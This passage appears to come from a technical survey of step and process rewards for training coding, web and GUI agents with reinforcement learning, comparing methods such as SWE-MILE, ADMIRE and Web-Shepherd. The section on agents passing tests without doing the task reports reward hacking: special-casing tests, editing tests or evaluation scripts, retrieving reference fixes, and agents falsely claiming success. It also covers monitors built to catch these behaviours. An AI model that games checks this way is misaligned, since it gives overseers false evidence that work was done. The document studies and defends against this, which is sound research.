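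When all 16 attempts at a task fail, SWE-MILE discards the group and may try the task again later. This gives up a signal that TRACE can learn from, but it avoids the situation in which GRPO's division turned tiny step rewards into large updates in Wang's experiments. A failed attempt keeps the potential it has reached, so the shaping theorem's guarantee doesn't apply, but that potential is always below 0.25.

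### The second sandbox

Running the tests after each edit could slow training considerably, so SWE-MILE starts every attempt with two identical sandboxes, which are isolated copies of the repository and its software. The agent works in one. Whenever an action changes a file, the other repeats the action and runs the hidden tests while the model writes its next turn.

Cui and colleagues measured the added time over 9,600 attempts. An attempt averaged 47 turns, four of which triggered the tests. Repeating an action and testing the result took about 9 seconds, or 36 seconds per attempt, but nearly all of this overlapped with the agent's own work. The added delay was 2.07 seconds, while generating the model's text took 327 seconds.

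Testing takes much longer when the agent has to write a whole program from a specification. A test run took 309 seconds on average and each attempt needed about 27 runs, so half an hour of work by the agent required more than two hours of testing. Cui and colleagues used four test sandboxes per attempt and let the remaining tests run while other attempts continued.

The reward for these tasks is also different. It uses the number of passing tests instead of the fraction, multiplies the change by 0.1, and limits each step to a gain of 3 tests or a loss of 6. Because of these limits, gains and losses no longer cancel out. Breaking 30 tests at once loses 0.6, but repairing them three at a time earns 3.0. The limits also favor splitting up edits, since making 30 new tests pass earns 0.3 in one edit but 3.0 in ten edits of 3 tests each. The trained agents took fewer turns than the baselines, so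 they do not seem to have exploited the limits, but agents trained for longer might.

### Results and ablations

Cui and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to repair bugs on 1,952 Python tasks, using several methods with the same agent software. One baseline, GraphGPO, joins the states from all attempts into a graph and credits an action for moving closer to a successful state. Another, *SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026), uses a model to score finished attempts. It is unrelated to the search method TRACE. The scores are percentages of problems solved, averaged over four attempts per problem.

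| Training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Turns on Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6 | 30.8 | 80 |
| GRPO | 58.2 | 33.9 | 114 |
| GiGPO | 58.4 | 34.7 | 94 |
| GraphGPO | 59.9 | 35.1 | 91 |
| SWE-TRACE | 60.5 | 36.6 | 117 |
| SWE-MILE | 63.8 | 39.3 | 82 |

Cui and colleagues ran the second sandbox for GiGPO and GraphGPO too, so these baselines had access to the same evidence. To find enough matching states, the researchers treated two states as equal if the same numbers of tests passed and the agent had found and read the same relevant files. Rewarding changes in the test results directly worked better than using those results to match states.

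Removing parts of SWE-MILE shows which ones matter:

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 63.8 | 39.3 |
| GRPO's outcome advantage | 62.7 | 38.2 |
| No navigation potential | 62.0 | 38.0 |
| No look-ahead | 61.4 | 38.3 |
| No verification potential | 60.7 | 35.8 |
| No step credit from either potential | 59.4 | 34.7 |

The last row gives the fairest estimate of the gain from step credit, 4.4 and 4.6 points. Most of that gain depends on the tests. A designer who doesn't know which files are relevant could leave out the navigation potential and lose less than 2 points.

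Cui and colleagues report results from the best checkpoint of each run, which inflates every method's scores, and they don't report how much results vary between training runs. The attempts may also be shorter because SWE-MILE reduces the final reward when an agent passes the tests but keeps working until it reaches the turn limit. An agent that fixes the bug at turn 50 and continues to turn 200 earns 0.25, whereas the version without step credit gave every such attempt 0.6.

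On two benchmarks for writing whole programs, a larger model scored higher with SWE-MILE than with GRPO: 54.7 versus 51.3 on Doc2Repo, and 33.1 versus 28.0 on NL2Repo-Bench.

### What SWE-MILE requires

To use the full method, a designer must know which files matter and be able to run the hidden tests mid-attempt and read each result. The format of test results differs between programming languages, so each new language needs its own parser. The method also treats all tests in a group as equally important, although one may cover the central bug and another a detail.

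The second sandbox must also reach the same state when it repeats the agent's actions. This usually holds for repositories in a closed sandbox, where the result depends only on the files and commands. It fails when the agent downloads changing data or calls a live service. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) relies on the same repeatability to assign credit to individual steps by branching, again without a trained reward model.

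Faulty tests do more damage under SWE-MILE than under an outcome reward. If a test requires a name that the task doesn't state, a good edit earns no credit when the agent makes it. A weak test gives credit to a bad edit even if the attempt later fails.

### Using a model to judge the debugging

Other designs use a model to judge how well the agent worked. In *SWE-Shepherd*, Dihan (2026) trained a process reward model on more than 15,000 steps from SWE-bench attempts. The training labels came from rules of thumb, such as whether a step opened a relevant file, changed the right one or repeated an earlier action. At each turn, the model scored several possible actions and the agent took the one with the highest score. Dihan did not use the model for reinforcement learning.

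The agent solved 51 of 100 problems with the reward model and 57 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. With the model, it took fewer steps (12.2 against 15.2) but cost almost twice as much to run. A more serious problem may be that the model scored steps in solved and unsolved problems almost the same, with averages of 0.489 and 0.482. A designer could have checked this before using the model.

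SWE-TRACE also calls its judge a process reward model, but the judge scores only the completed attempt. One model writes a rubric for the issue, which might name the function to change and the number of steps that seems reasonable. A second model scores the attempt from 0 to 1 against it. With $s$ as that score and $\gamma$ as a constant between 0.5 and 1, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} \gamma + (1-\gamma)\,s & \text{if the tests pass} \\ (1-\gamma)\,s & \text{if they fail} \end{cases}$$

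If $\gamma$ is 0.7, failed attempts earn at most 0.3 and successful ones at least 0.7, so an attempt that fails the tests always earns less than one that passes, however tidy its work. But SWE-TRACE keeps GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which enlarges small differences in reward when every attempt fails.

Han and colleagues found that the rubric raised the share of solved problems from 61.1% to 63.5% with a 30-billion-parameter model and reduced the text generated per problem by about 10%. Cui and colleagues rebuilt it with a different judge and found a similar gain in accuracy, 2.3 points over GRPO, but their version's attempts were about 10% longer than GRPO's, not shorter.

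Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *BEYOND BINARY VERIFIABLE REWARDS*, do without a separate judge. In their method, behavioural self-rewarding, the model that is being trained also compares its own attempts:

1. The program groups the attempts at a task by test result. In the main version, only the failures continue.
2. The model sees two failed attempts, without their reasoning, together with the issue and the reference patch. It picks the attempt that made more useful progress and says whether its preference is slight, clear or strong.
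3. After several such comparisons, a statistical model turns the preferences into a score for each attempt.
4. Attempts with scores near the average get no bonus. The others get up to 0.15 added or subtracted.

The model has access to the reference only when acting as a judge, not while solving the task. With the bonus, every failure still earns a lower reward than every success, but GRPO's division would enlarge the bonus in the same way as SWE-TRACE's rubric scores.

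A 14-billion-parameter model trained with this method for 400 steps solved 34.7% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 32.1% when trained on test results alone. In a shorter run, Wu and colleagues also tested random bonuses of the same size. The model scored 30.9% with random bonuses, 31.0% without bonuses and 33.2% with bonuses based on the model's own preferences, so the content of the judgements seems to matter. The reported variation covers repeated evaluations of a trained model, not repeated training runs.

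The next table compares SWE-bench Verified results for each method with and without its step or process signal. The rows use different models and agent software, so only the differences within a row are meaningful.

| Method | What gets a score | Without it (%) | With it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-MILE, 9 billion | Each step, from files and tests | 59.4 | 63.8 |
| SWE-TRACE, 4 billion | Whole attempt, by rubric | 36.2 | 38.9 |
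| SWE-TRACE, 30 billion | Whole attempt, by rubric | 61.1 | 63.5 |
| Self-rewarding, 14 billion | Whole failed attempt, by comparison | 32.1 | 34.7 |
| Self-rewarding, 32 billion | Whole failed attempt, by comparison | 34.4 | 35.5 |
| SWE-Shepherd, no training | Each candidate action | 57 | 51 |

A judge can also select training examples. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a model solved 48.0% of problems before fine-tuning. It solved 46.8% after fine-tuning on attempts that had passed the tests, and 50.6% when a rubric-based judge had also filtered those attempts. The paper attributes the drop to normal fluctuation. If so, part of the 3.8-point gap between the two fine-tuned results may also be noise.

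### Training on final test results alone

The computing effort behind a step reward could instead pay for more attempts. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, argue that outcome rewards appear to fail on hard tasks mostly because researchers sample too few attempts. If attempts succeed independently with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $n$ contains both a success and a failure, as GRPO needs, is

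$$P = 1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

For a task that the agent solves 5% of the time, the chance of at least one success is 34% with 8 attempts and 81% with 32. The signal also becomes less erratic with more attempts. Among groups with any successes, 83% have only one when there are 8 attempts, compared with 40% when there are 32, and a single success dominates the update. Very hard tasks need many more attempts, however. At a success rate of 1%, it takes about 160 to reach the same 80% chance.

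CANOPY uses large groups and keeps the hardest tasks. It makes only one update from each batch of attempts and penalizes the policy for moving far from the original model. It gives no partial credit for passing some of the tests, since an agent can pass a few while following an approach that cannot work. This is also a fair objection to SWE-MILE, although its ablations suggest that partial credit helped more than it misled.

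CANOPY raised Qwen3.5-9B's score on SWE-bench Verified by 16.6 points, while SWE-MILE raised the same model's score by 10.2. These results don't establish that CANOPY is the better method, because the agent software and training tasks differ, and CANOPY also allows the trained agent more turns and text at test time. They do show that a weak GRPO baseline can exaggerate the value of step rewards. *SWE-Universe* (2026) also reports a large gain from pass-or-fail rewards. After tasks that were too easy or too hard for the model were removed, training raised its score on a multilingual version of SWE-bench from about 32% to 42.0%.

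A designer choosing between the two approaches should train an agent with each, using the same tasks, agent software and total computing time. None of these papers reports such a comparison.

### How agents pass tests without doing the task

Agents can pass weak tests by accident. Zhang and colleagues examined 1,854 different patches, written by an untrained model, that passed the tests on their audited tasks. At least 26.1% were wrong because they broke something that no test covered. Yet adding tests that caught about a quarter of these patches made no detectable difference to the trained model's scores. In this experiment, tests that accepted wrong patches seem to have done less harm than tests that rejected correct ones.

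Deliberate attacks expose more gaps in the tests. In a November 2026 version of the audit, Rajan asked models to write patches that pass the tests without solving the issue. On 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4 found a passing patch that behaved differently from the reference 22.4% of the time, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so 57.8% of the time. The models could see the tests and part of the reference, which a policy in training cannot, and some of the differing patches may be valid alternatives. When Rajan counted only differences on cases stated in the issue, Sonnet 5.5's rate was 21.8%.

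Many of these patches use *special-casing*, in which the code recognises the test instead of solving the problem. One patch checked its caller and changed its behaviour only inside two tests. Special-casing also occurs in training data, where no one asked for it. One repair skipped exactly the path the test checked, and another recognised the test's random numbers and returned answers from a table. In Rajan's reviews, 6.9%, 5.4% and 2.3% of the sampled repairs in three public training sets were judged wrong although they had passed the tests.

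Agents can also interfere with the check or find the answer elsewhere. The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, reviewed attempts by one of its coding models, which passed the tests 60.0% of the time overall:

| Behaviour | Share of attempts (%) | Passed the tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting to visible tests | 30.0 | 51.6 |
| Changing the evaluation scripts | 8.3 | 41.5 |
| Changing the tests | 3.7 | 47.3 |
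| Retrieving the solution | 4.3 | 72.3 |

Agents did not score higher on average when they used the first three behaviours, perhaps because the team had already closed some loopholes or because agents resort to these behaviours on hard tasks. They did score higher when they retrieved the solution, and an outcome reward would make that behaviour more common.

### Detecting and preventing it

The Qwen Team responded with a monitor that looks for suspicious actions, such as opening the original fix on GitHub, and penalizes the tokens involved. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent searches new attempts for tricks that the monitor missed. These are the averages over three versions of SWE-bench:

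| Result | Without monitor (%) | With monitor (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without suspicious actions | 40.2 | 60.5 |
| Passed with suspicious actions | 28.6 | 0.6 |
| All passes | 68.8 | 61.1 |

A developer who looked only at the total pass rate would have chosen the model that cheats. But the same monitor was used in training and to classify passes as clean, so the first row would include passes that used tricks it cannot recognise. The monitor checks the agent's commands, file accesses and edits, so it is less likely than a penalty on written reasoning to teach the model to hide its intentions.

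Some attacks are easier to block than to detect. The software can restore the original test files before scoring, remove later versions of the code from the repository's history, and cut off the network when the task doesn't need it. SWE-MILE's software reverts any edit to a protected test file and penalizes the step.

Detecting special-casing requires tests that play no part in the reward. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 programs to write, with visible tests for individual features and hidden tests that combine them. All the agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Instead of a working compiler, one agent wrote a 2,900-line table of the test inputs. The gap between the two scores also grew with the size of the program. Among the worst tenth of runs, it rose by about 27 points for each tenfold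 increase in code. As with a judge's score, a gap that grows during training is a warning that the agent may be exploiting the tests used for the reward.

The gap can also come from ordinary bugs that only the hidden tests reveal, so *Countdown-Code* (2026) uses a monitor to separate confirmed cheating from ordinary failures. After one model was trained with reinforcement learning, the monitor confirmed cheating in 41% of its solutions that passed the visible tests of a standard coding benchmark.

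When a designer adds a test to close a gap in the existing tests, the new test needs checking too. In Rajan's experiments, 61.9% of the repair tests that a model wrote failed on the reference patch, so they would have rejected a correct fix. A model judge was also wrong about whether certain tests blocked a known exploit. It claimed that they did, but this was false in 30 of the 61 cases that Rajan could settle by running the code. A designer should run each new test on both patches and keep it only if the reference passes and the exploit fails. Other correct repairs should pass as well, because rejecting correct repairs is the error that made more than half of SWE-Gym's tasks unreliable.

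## Web navigation and computer use

A web agent may use a browser to find information or to complete a task. Finding a museum's opening hours is close to question answering with search, since the answer is short, opening pages does no harm, and the text the agent has read stays in its context. Rewards like IGPO and TRACE should need little change for such searches, and TRACE's tests on BrowseComp-Plus cover long ones. Booking a ticket is different because success is a change in the museum's records. No short gold answer describes that change, several routes through the site can produce it, and the agent may be unable to cancel a wrong booking.

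Training on one kind of task doesn't necessarily help with another. *ProgRM* (2025) introduces a step reward for agents that use a phone and tests it in the WikiHow app. On tasks such as bookmarking or rating an article, training raised the success rate from 16% to between 78% and 88%, depending on the reward. On tasks that asked a question about an article, the rate fell from 17.5% to between 12.5% and 15%. The drop amounts to only one or two of about 40 tasks, but training brought no gain.

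### Checking what changed

The designer of a simulated site controls its database, so after a booking task, a program can check that the orders table has one new row with the right date and number of tickets. The agent can pass this check by any route that produces the right booking. The program should also compare the rest of the database with a copy from before the attempt, because an agent can book the right tickets but also sign the user up for a newsletter.

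The screen provides weaker evidence. In *VeriCUA*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out that an attempt can look successful even if the agent's edits remain unsaved. After the attempt ends, their verifier looks at the application, lists what the task requires, and then inspects the screen, files or databases for evidence on each requirement. The agent's report that it has finished can suggest where to look, but never counts as evidence.

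VeriCUA was tested on AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, and OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks. A model that judged attempts from the recorded observations marked 15.4% of failed attempts as successful on AndroidWorld and 27.9% on OSWorld. VeriCUA reduced these rates to 7.7% and 13.9%. However, it gave no verdict on 18% and 22% of attempts, and the comparison counts those as failures. In training, dropping such attempts would be better than giving them a reward of 0.

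### WebShop's partial credit

WebShop's partial marks for a purchase come from this formula:

$$r = r_{\text{type}} \cdot \frac{m_{\text{att}} + m_{\text{opt}} + \mathbf{1}[\text{price within limit}]}{n_{\text{att}} + n_{\text{opt}} + 1}$$

Here $n_{\text{att}}$ and $n_{\text{opt}}$ are the numbers of attributes and options in the instruction, and $m_{\text{att}}$ and $m_{\text{opt}}$ are how many of them the purchase matches. The factor $r_{\text{type}}$ is 1 for the right type of product and lower for the wrong type.

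Suppose the agent must buy a machine-washable, long-sleeved shirt in navy, size medium, for under 40 dollars. The instruction contains two attributes, two options and a price limit. The agent finds a shirt with both attributes for 35 dollars and picks navy, but orders a large. Its reward is $(2 + 1 + 1)/5 = 0.8$, and the attempt doesn't count as a success.

Training on this score can favour careless shopping. An agent that always buys a nearly right product averages 0.8 without ever succeeding, while one that finds exactly the right product in 70% of attempts and runs out of turns in the rest averages only 0.7. WebShop results therefore need both the average score and the success rate, which *VH-GPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports. When scores are close together, small step rewards also dominate GRPO's updates, as happened in the WebShop runs that collapsed in the "Dark Room" experiments.

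A designer could also apply the formula to whatever product page is open and use the result as a potential. Opening the shirt's page would earn 0.6, and choosing the right colour and size would earn 0.2 each.

### A model's verdict on live sites

On a live site, the designer usually can't query the database, so a model has to judge the attempt from screenshots and the list of actions. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares such judges with human labels on web tasks. The judge from WebVoyager wrongly passed at least 45% of failed attempts, and the newer WebJudge at least 22%. The paper's own judge, the Universal Verifier, wrongly passed between 1% and 8%. The three designs use different models (GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5.2), which may explain part of the gap.

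These errors matter most when the agent rarely succeeds. Suppose the agent completes the task in 20% of its attempts and the judge recognises 90% of those successes:

| Share of failed attempts that the judge passes | Share of rewarded attempts that failed |
|---|---|
| 45% | 67% |
| 22% | 49% |
| 5% | 18% |

With the least accurate of these judges, two-thirds of the rewarded attempts would be failures.

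There is some evidence that better judges train better agents. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) compared judges on 931 human-labelled attempts at phone tasks. The judges' accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. When the researchers trained agents with some of these judges as the reward, the more accurate judges produced better agents. The least accurate judge in the comparison had been trained on web attempts, so a trained judge may not transfer even from websites to phone apps.

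Part of the difficulty is that agents often claim success when they have failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied this in simulated customer service and app tasks. On the customer service tasks, no model judge scored above 0.65 at detecting false claims, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The Universal Verifier gives two scores, one for whether the user's goal was met and one for how well the agent worked. If the agent finds the right product but a login page blocks the purchase, the outcome score is 0, but the process score can still be full. This is useful on live sites, where a sold-out product or a CAPTCHA can stop an agent that made good choices. The process score is the share of points the agent earned on the criteria that apply. If the instruction is to buy organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if there are none, only one of the two purchases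 counts. A separate check looks for unrequested actions, such as adding a warranty to the order. The process score is a single number for the whole attempt, so it doesn't assign credit to individual steps.

### Actions that cannot be undone

A web agent can't always try several actions and keep the best, as a model can with solutions to a mathematics problem, because some actions can't be undone. *Web-Shepherd* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of buying a non-refundable plane ticket. Methods that branch from an earlier state therefore need a copy of the site that the designer can reset. When every attempt at a task fails, VH-GPO, for example, restores a state from one of those attempts and has a stronger model continue until the agent being trained can finish alone. Li and colleagues report that a 1.5-billion-parameter agent trained with VH-GPO reached a success rate of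 77.3% on WebShop, compared with 71.6% for GRPO.

Because some web actions are irreversible, a step reward should measure the change in the agent's chance of success rather than whether it reaches the next page. Suppose an agent has filled in a booking form correctly and has a 90% chance of success. It then changes the date by mistake and submits the form, which reduces the chance to zero. A reward based on the change in that chance totals −0.9 over these two steps. A reward for reaching the confirmation page would be positive, even though the agent has bought a ticket for the wrong date.

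It is safer for the designer to set the milestone before submission and check the form's contents there. When the agent trains on a live site, software can intercept the final click and score the completed form instead. The agent never sees what happens after the click, so the designer still needs a simulated site to teach it to handle a rejected payment.

### How ADMIRE sets milestones

Zheng, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents*, designed a step reward called ADMIRE for agents that operate a phone through its screen. It requires a program that can check the final result, but nobody has to write the milestones by hand:

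1. When the agent first succeeds at a task, GPT-4o reads the actions and screenshots and lists only the steps that the task required. It replaces names, dates and other details with placeholders.
2. When a later attempt succeeds, GPT-4o compares it with the list. Its instructions are to keep the list unless the new attempt reveals a clearly shorter or more precise route.
3. At every step, a small language model converts a description of the agent's action and the next milestone into vectors. If their cosine similarity is above 0.75, the step hits the milestone and the following milestone becomes the target.

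The agent has to reach the milestones in order, and a milestone counts as reached when the description of an action resembles it. On 500 pairs of actions and milestones, this matching agreed with human labels 81.3% of the time and took 11 seconds. GPT-4o agreed 85.4% of the time but took 780 seconds. A match doesn't show that the action succeeded, although Zheng and colleagues call the milestones verifiable. If the agent taps "Save" and the app shows an error, the milestone can still count as reached.

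ADMIRE treats successes and failures differently. In a successful attempt, a hit earns its similarity score $s$ and all other steps earn nothing. In a failed attempt, every step earns the fraction of milestones reached so far, and a hit earns an additional $0.5s$. The full reward for step $t$ is

$$R_t = O + 0.5 f_t + \lambda m_t$$

where $O$ is 1 for a successful attempt and 0 otherwise, $f_t$ is −1 if the action has an invalid format and 0 otherwise, and $m_t$ is the milestone reward. The weight $\lambda$ starts at 0.3 and shrinks by 1% per training epoch. The algorithm then normalises $R_t$ over all steps of all attempts at the task.

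Suppose the task is to create a contact, with four milestones: open the contacts app, tap the add button, enter the details and save. One attempt reaches the first three milestones with a similarity of 0.9 each but never saves. Another attempt takes five steps and reaches none of the milestones.

| Step | $m_t$ | $R_t$ | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the contacts app | 0.70 | 0.21 | +0.65 |
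| Tap the add button | 0.95 | 0.285 | +1.22 |
| Scroll | 0.50 | 0.15 | +0.20 |
| Enter the details | 1.20 | 0.36 | +1.78 |
| Leave without saving | 0.75 | 0.225 | +0.77 |
| Each step of the other attempt | 0 | 0 | −0.93 |

Leaving without saving ruined the attempt, yet it gets a larger advantage than opening the app because ADMIRE rewards the level of progress rather than the change in it. The problem is limited to groups with few or no successes, since a step in a failed attempt gets at most 0.45 and a correctly formatted step in a successful attempt gets at least 1.

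Even so, this reward for failed attempts seems to help. Zheng and colleagues tested three changes, and success fell most when they removed the fraction $k/K$ (milestones reached out of the total) from the reward for failed attempts. Success also fell when they added the fraction to the reward for successful attempts, while keeping $\lambda$ constant did no harm.

ADMIRE can't help with a task until the agent has succeeded at it once. By epoch 100, 83.8% of the training tasks had milestones, and by the end 92.7% did.

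### ADMIRE's results

Zheng and colleagues trained models of two sizes on AndroidWorld and also tested them on MobileMiniWob++, a set of small web-style tasks not used in training. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Reward | 3B, AndroidWorld | 3B, MobileMiniWob++ | 7B, AndroidWorld | 7B, MobileMiniWob++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 18.1 | 52.1 | 32.8 | 57.6 |
| Outcome | 26.7 | 55.6 | 39.7 | 51.1 |
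| GPT-4o scores each step | 27.5 | 54.3 | 36.2 | 58.8 |
| Fixed milestones written by people | 28.4 | 55.6 | 41.4 | 63.0 |
| ADMIRE | 31.0 | 57.6 | 44.0 | 61.1 |

The paper's headline gain of more than 10 points is over the untrained models. Compared with the outcome reward, ADMIRE added 4.3 points on AndroidWorld at both model sizes, or five of the benchmark's 116 tasks. Fixed milestones provided 1.7 of those points, and with the larger model they beat ADMIRE on MobileMiniWob++. A designer with a small set of tasks could therefore start with a handwritten list of milestones. Training was 13% slower with ADMIRE than with the outcome reward, and 133% slower when GPT-4o scored each step.

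They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on WebShop and ALFWorld with three optimisers: GRPO, RLOO (which skips the division by the standard deviation) and DAPO. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that filters out groups in which all attempts succeed or all fail.

| Optimiser | Reward | ALFWorld success (%) | WebShop success (%) | WebShop score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Outcome | 75.8 | 50.0 | 74.7 |
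| GRPO | GPT-4o scores each step | 76.6 | 51.7 | 75.4 |
| GRPO | ADMIRE | 78.1 | 57.0 | 81.9 |
| RLOO | Outcome | 76.1 | 57.0 | 80.5 |
| RLOO | GPT-4o scores each step | 72.7 | 58.6 | 80.8 |
| RLOO | ADMIRE | 84.4 | 63.3 | 80.7 |
| DAPO | Outcome | 78.9 | 71.9 | 82.2 |
| DAPO | GPT-4o scores each step | 85.1 | 75.0 | 85.5 |
| DAPO | ADMIRE | 87.5 | 78.1 | 85.7 |

DAPO with ADMIRE scored highest overall on both benchmarks, but not on every type of task. On ALFWorld tasks with two objects, RLOO with ADMIRE reached 70.4%, compared with 64.7% for DAPO with ADMIRE. On picking up and placing a single object, DAPO reached 94.9% with GPT-4o's step scores and 93.8% with ADMIRE.

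ADMIRE's gain over the outcome reward also depends on the optimiser. The gain was largest with GRPO on WebShop (7.0 points) and with DAPO on ALFWorld (8.6 points). With RLOO, ADMIRE raised WebShop success by 6.3 points but barely changed the partial-credit score, so someone comparing only the scores would have missed the improvement.

The choice of optimiser mattered more than the reward on WebShop. Replacing GRPO with DAPO raised success by 21.9 points without any step reward. Baselines also vary widely between papers. For 1.5-billion-parameter agents trained with GRPO on WebShop, Zheng and colleagues report a baseline of 50.0%, while Li and colleagues report 71.6%. That gap is three times ADMIRE's gain, so only comparisons within a paper are useful for judging the reward.

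### Trained step scorers

ADMIRE derives its milestones during training. A designer can instead train a model in advance to score steps. One such model, Web-Shepherd, writes a checklist for the task. After each proposed action, it estimates whether each item is done, in progress or not done. Each item counts 1 if done and 0.5 if in progress. With one of four items done and another in progress, the score is $1.5/4 = 0.375$.

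*WebArbiter* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares two possible actions without using a checklist. It writes out criteria that fit the task and the current page, then picks the better action. ProgRM estimates what fraction of the task is complete and rewards the change in that estimate. Its training labels come from sequences of actions shared by successful attempts, or from milestones built into the environment.

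| | Web-Shepherd | WebArbiter | ProgRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | About 40,000 pairs of actions, with checklists | About 30,000 pairs from the same collection | 10,438 attempts in one phone app |
| Accuracy | 43.3% at picking the right action out of five | 74.6% on the same test | 90.7% or 94.0% at telling success from failure |
| Use in the experiments | Choosing between actions | Choosing between actions | Reward for training |
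| Gain | 10.9 points over no scorer | 17.0 points over no scorer | 0.7 or 3.3 points over a trained outcome model |

In the experiments with Web-Shepherd and WebArbiter, GPT-4o-mini proposed five actions at each step and the scorer chose one. The gains were measured on WebArena-lite, a set of 165 tasks on simulated sites. The extra proposals don't explain the gains, because GPT-4o-mini improved by less than a point when it used a checklist to choose among its own proposals. But neither paper trained an agent with its scorer, so neither shows a gain over an outcome reward. Web-Shepherd's scores did rise steadily in a sample of 30 successful attempts and stay fairly flat in 30 failed ones, which is encouraging.

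A step scorer can also transfer poorly between websites. Both scorers learned from actions on websites in the Mind2Web collection. The 8-billion-parameter Web-Shepherd picked the right action 73.7% of the time there, but its accuracy was only 25.5% on WorkArena, which simulates office software and where random choice would give 20%. WebArbiter's accuracy fell less, from 89.5% to 70.2%.

ProgRM is the only one of the three with a training result. Agents trained with it completed 62.0% of 150 test tasks when the progress labels came from the environment and 59.3% when they came from common sequences. Agents trained with an outcome model completed 58.7%, which is five tasks fewer than the first group and one fewer than the second. The outcome model was a weak baseline that wrongly passed 53% of failed attempts (22% of all attempts), so the experiment doesn't show that progress rewards would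 beat an accurate check of the final state.

### How step rewards go wrong on websites

Methods that reward intermediate steps can undervalue a good shortcut. In one test on the code-hosting site GitLab, the agent had to create a project milestone, and the "Issues" menu led there directly. Web-Shepherd's checklist called for going through "Project information", so Web-Shepherd favored that detour. ADMIRE can have a similar problem because it keeps one ordered list of milestones per task. An agent that skips the second milestone gets no credit for later ones until GPT-4o updates the list, although a successful attempt still earns the full outcome reward. ProgRM partly avoids this problem by storing several milestone sequences for a task and using the one that best fits an attempt.

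Another error is to reward an agent for visiting a page it doesn't use. In a second GitLab task, the agent had to find a particular merge request (a proposed code change) and reply to its author. Web-Shepherd gave credit for opening an unrelated merge request because the checklist only required opening one. WebArbiter favored using the search box instead. A designer can avoid this error by checking that the agent opened the right page, or by withholding credit until the agent uses information from the page, such as by copying an order number into a form.

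Scorers that read only a text version of the page also make mistakes. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, WebArbiter favored an action that hovered over a link to the user's to-do list instead of clicking it. It treated hovering as safer, but hovering had no effect. In another case, it approved a click because the agent's explanation mentioned the right button, although the click targeted a different element.

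A reward checklist can also fail to match the website. Kim and colleagues found that Web-Shepherd sometimes invented checklist items, such as using a filter that the site didn't have. A redesign can also make a correct checklist wrong. Milestones that describe results, such as "the basket contains the right shirt", are more likely to stay valid after a redesign than milestones that name buttons. Before each training run, a designer can replay a few known solutions and check that they still earn full credit. If one doesn't, either the site has changed or the checklist was wrong from the start.

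## Robots and simulated households

Much of the evidence about step rewards for household tasks comes from ALFWorld, including most of the "Dark Room" collapses and some of ADMIRE's gains. But ALFWorld describes its household in text, so an agent can do well there without solving most of the problems a robot faces.

### What ALFWorld leaves out

*VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes a successful attempt at looking at a book under a desk lamp in the household game ALFWorld. The agent needs three commands: go to the desk, pick up the book and use the lamp. The game describes the result of each command correctly, and the agent never drops the book or grips it at a bad angle. The game also detects when the task is complete. It gives a reward of 10 for success and subtracts 0.1 for an invalid command. With this reward, a 7-billion-parameter model reached a 95.5% success rate.

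A robot picks up a book through many small movements. In *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm using actions made up of seven numbers. Six set how far the gripper moves and rotates, for example 47 millimetres along one axis and 14 degrees around another, and the seventh opens or closes it. The robot receives a camera image, which doesn't show anything hidden behind the arm. The environment also provides no signal that a task is complete, such as a bowl being on a plate, so the designer needs a way to detect success.

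Attempts on a robot are also much slower. Chen and colleagues used 128 attempts for each of 150 updates, or 19,200 attempts, and the game reset itself after each one. In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) needed about an hour for 150 attempts on a physical robot. At that rate, 19,200 attempts would take 128 hours, and someone may have to put the objects back after each one.

### Sparse and dense rewards in Sokoban

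Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, is slightly closer to robotics when the agent sees the board as an image. Its moves are still discrete and always work. Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on boards of 6 by 6 squares with one box, using either of two rewards:

| Event | Sparse reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|
| Each step | 0 | −0.1 |
| The box enters a target | 0 | +1 |
| The box leaves a target | 0 | −1 |
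| The puzzle is solved | +10 | +10 |
| Invalid action | −0.1 | −0.1 |

They compared five algorithms. One version of PPO estimates a value before each token, and Turn-PPO estimates one before each turn. VETTA estimates both, using the turn's advantage as the average credit for a response and then raising or lowering the credit of individual tokens around that average.

| Algorithm | Solved with sparse reward (%) | Solved with dense reward (%) |
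|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 28.7 | 60.9 |
| GiGPO | 63.8 | 47.7 |
| PPO, by token | 35.4 | 29.2 |
| Turn-PPO | 78.1 | 78.7 |
| VETTA | 84.9 | 80.7 |

The dense reward raised GRPO's result by 32 points but lowered GiGPO's by 16. It gives the agent little information about its progress. With only one box, pushing it onto the target solves the puzzle, so the agent receives the extra point at the same time as the 10 for solving it. Until then, the dense reward adds only a penalty for each step. It doesn't penalize the agent for pushing the box into a corner, which makes the puzzle unsolvable. The comparison therefore mostly tests the effect of penalizing slow solutions.

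Each figure also comes from one trained model, and the three random seeds changed only how that model sampled its actions. In the similar experiment by Feng and colleagues, GRPO reached 67.1% and GiGPO 81.0%. Results differ so much between papers that the table is not enough to show whether dense rewards help.

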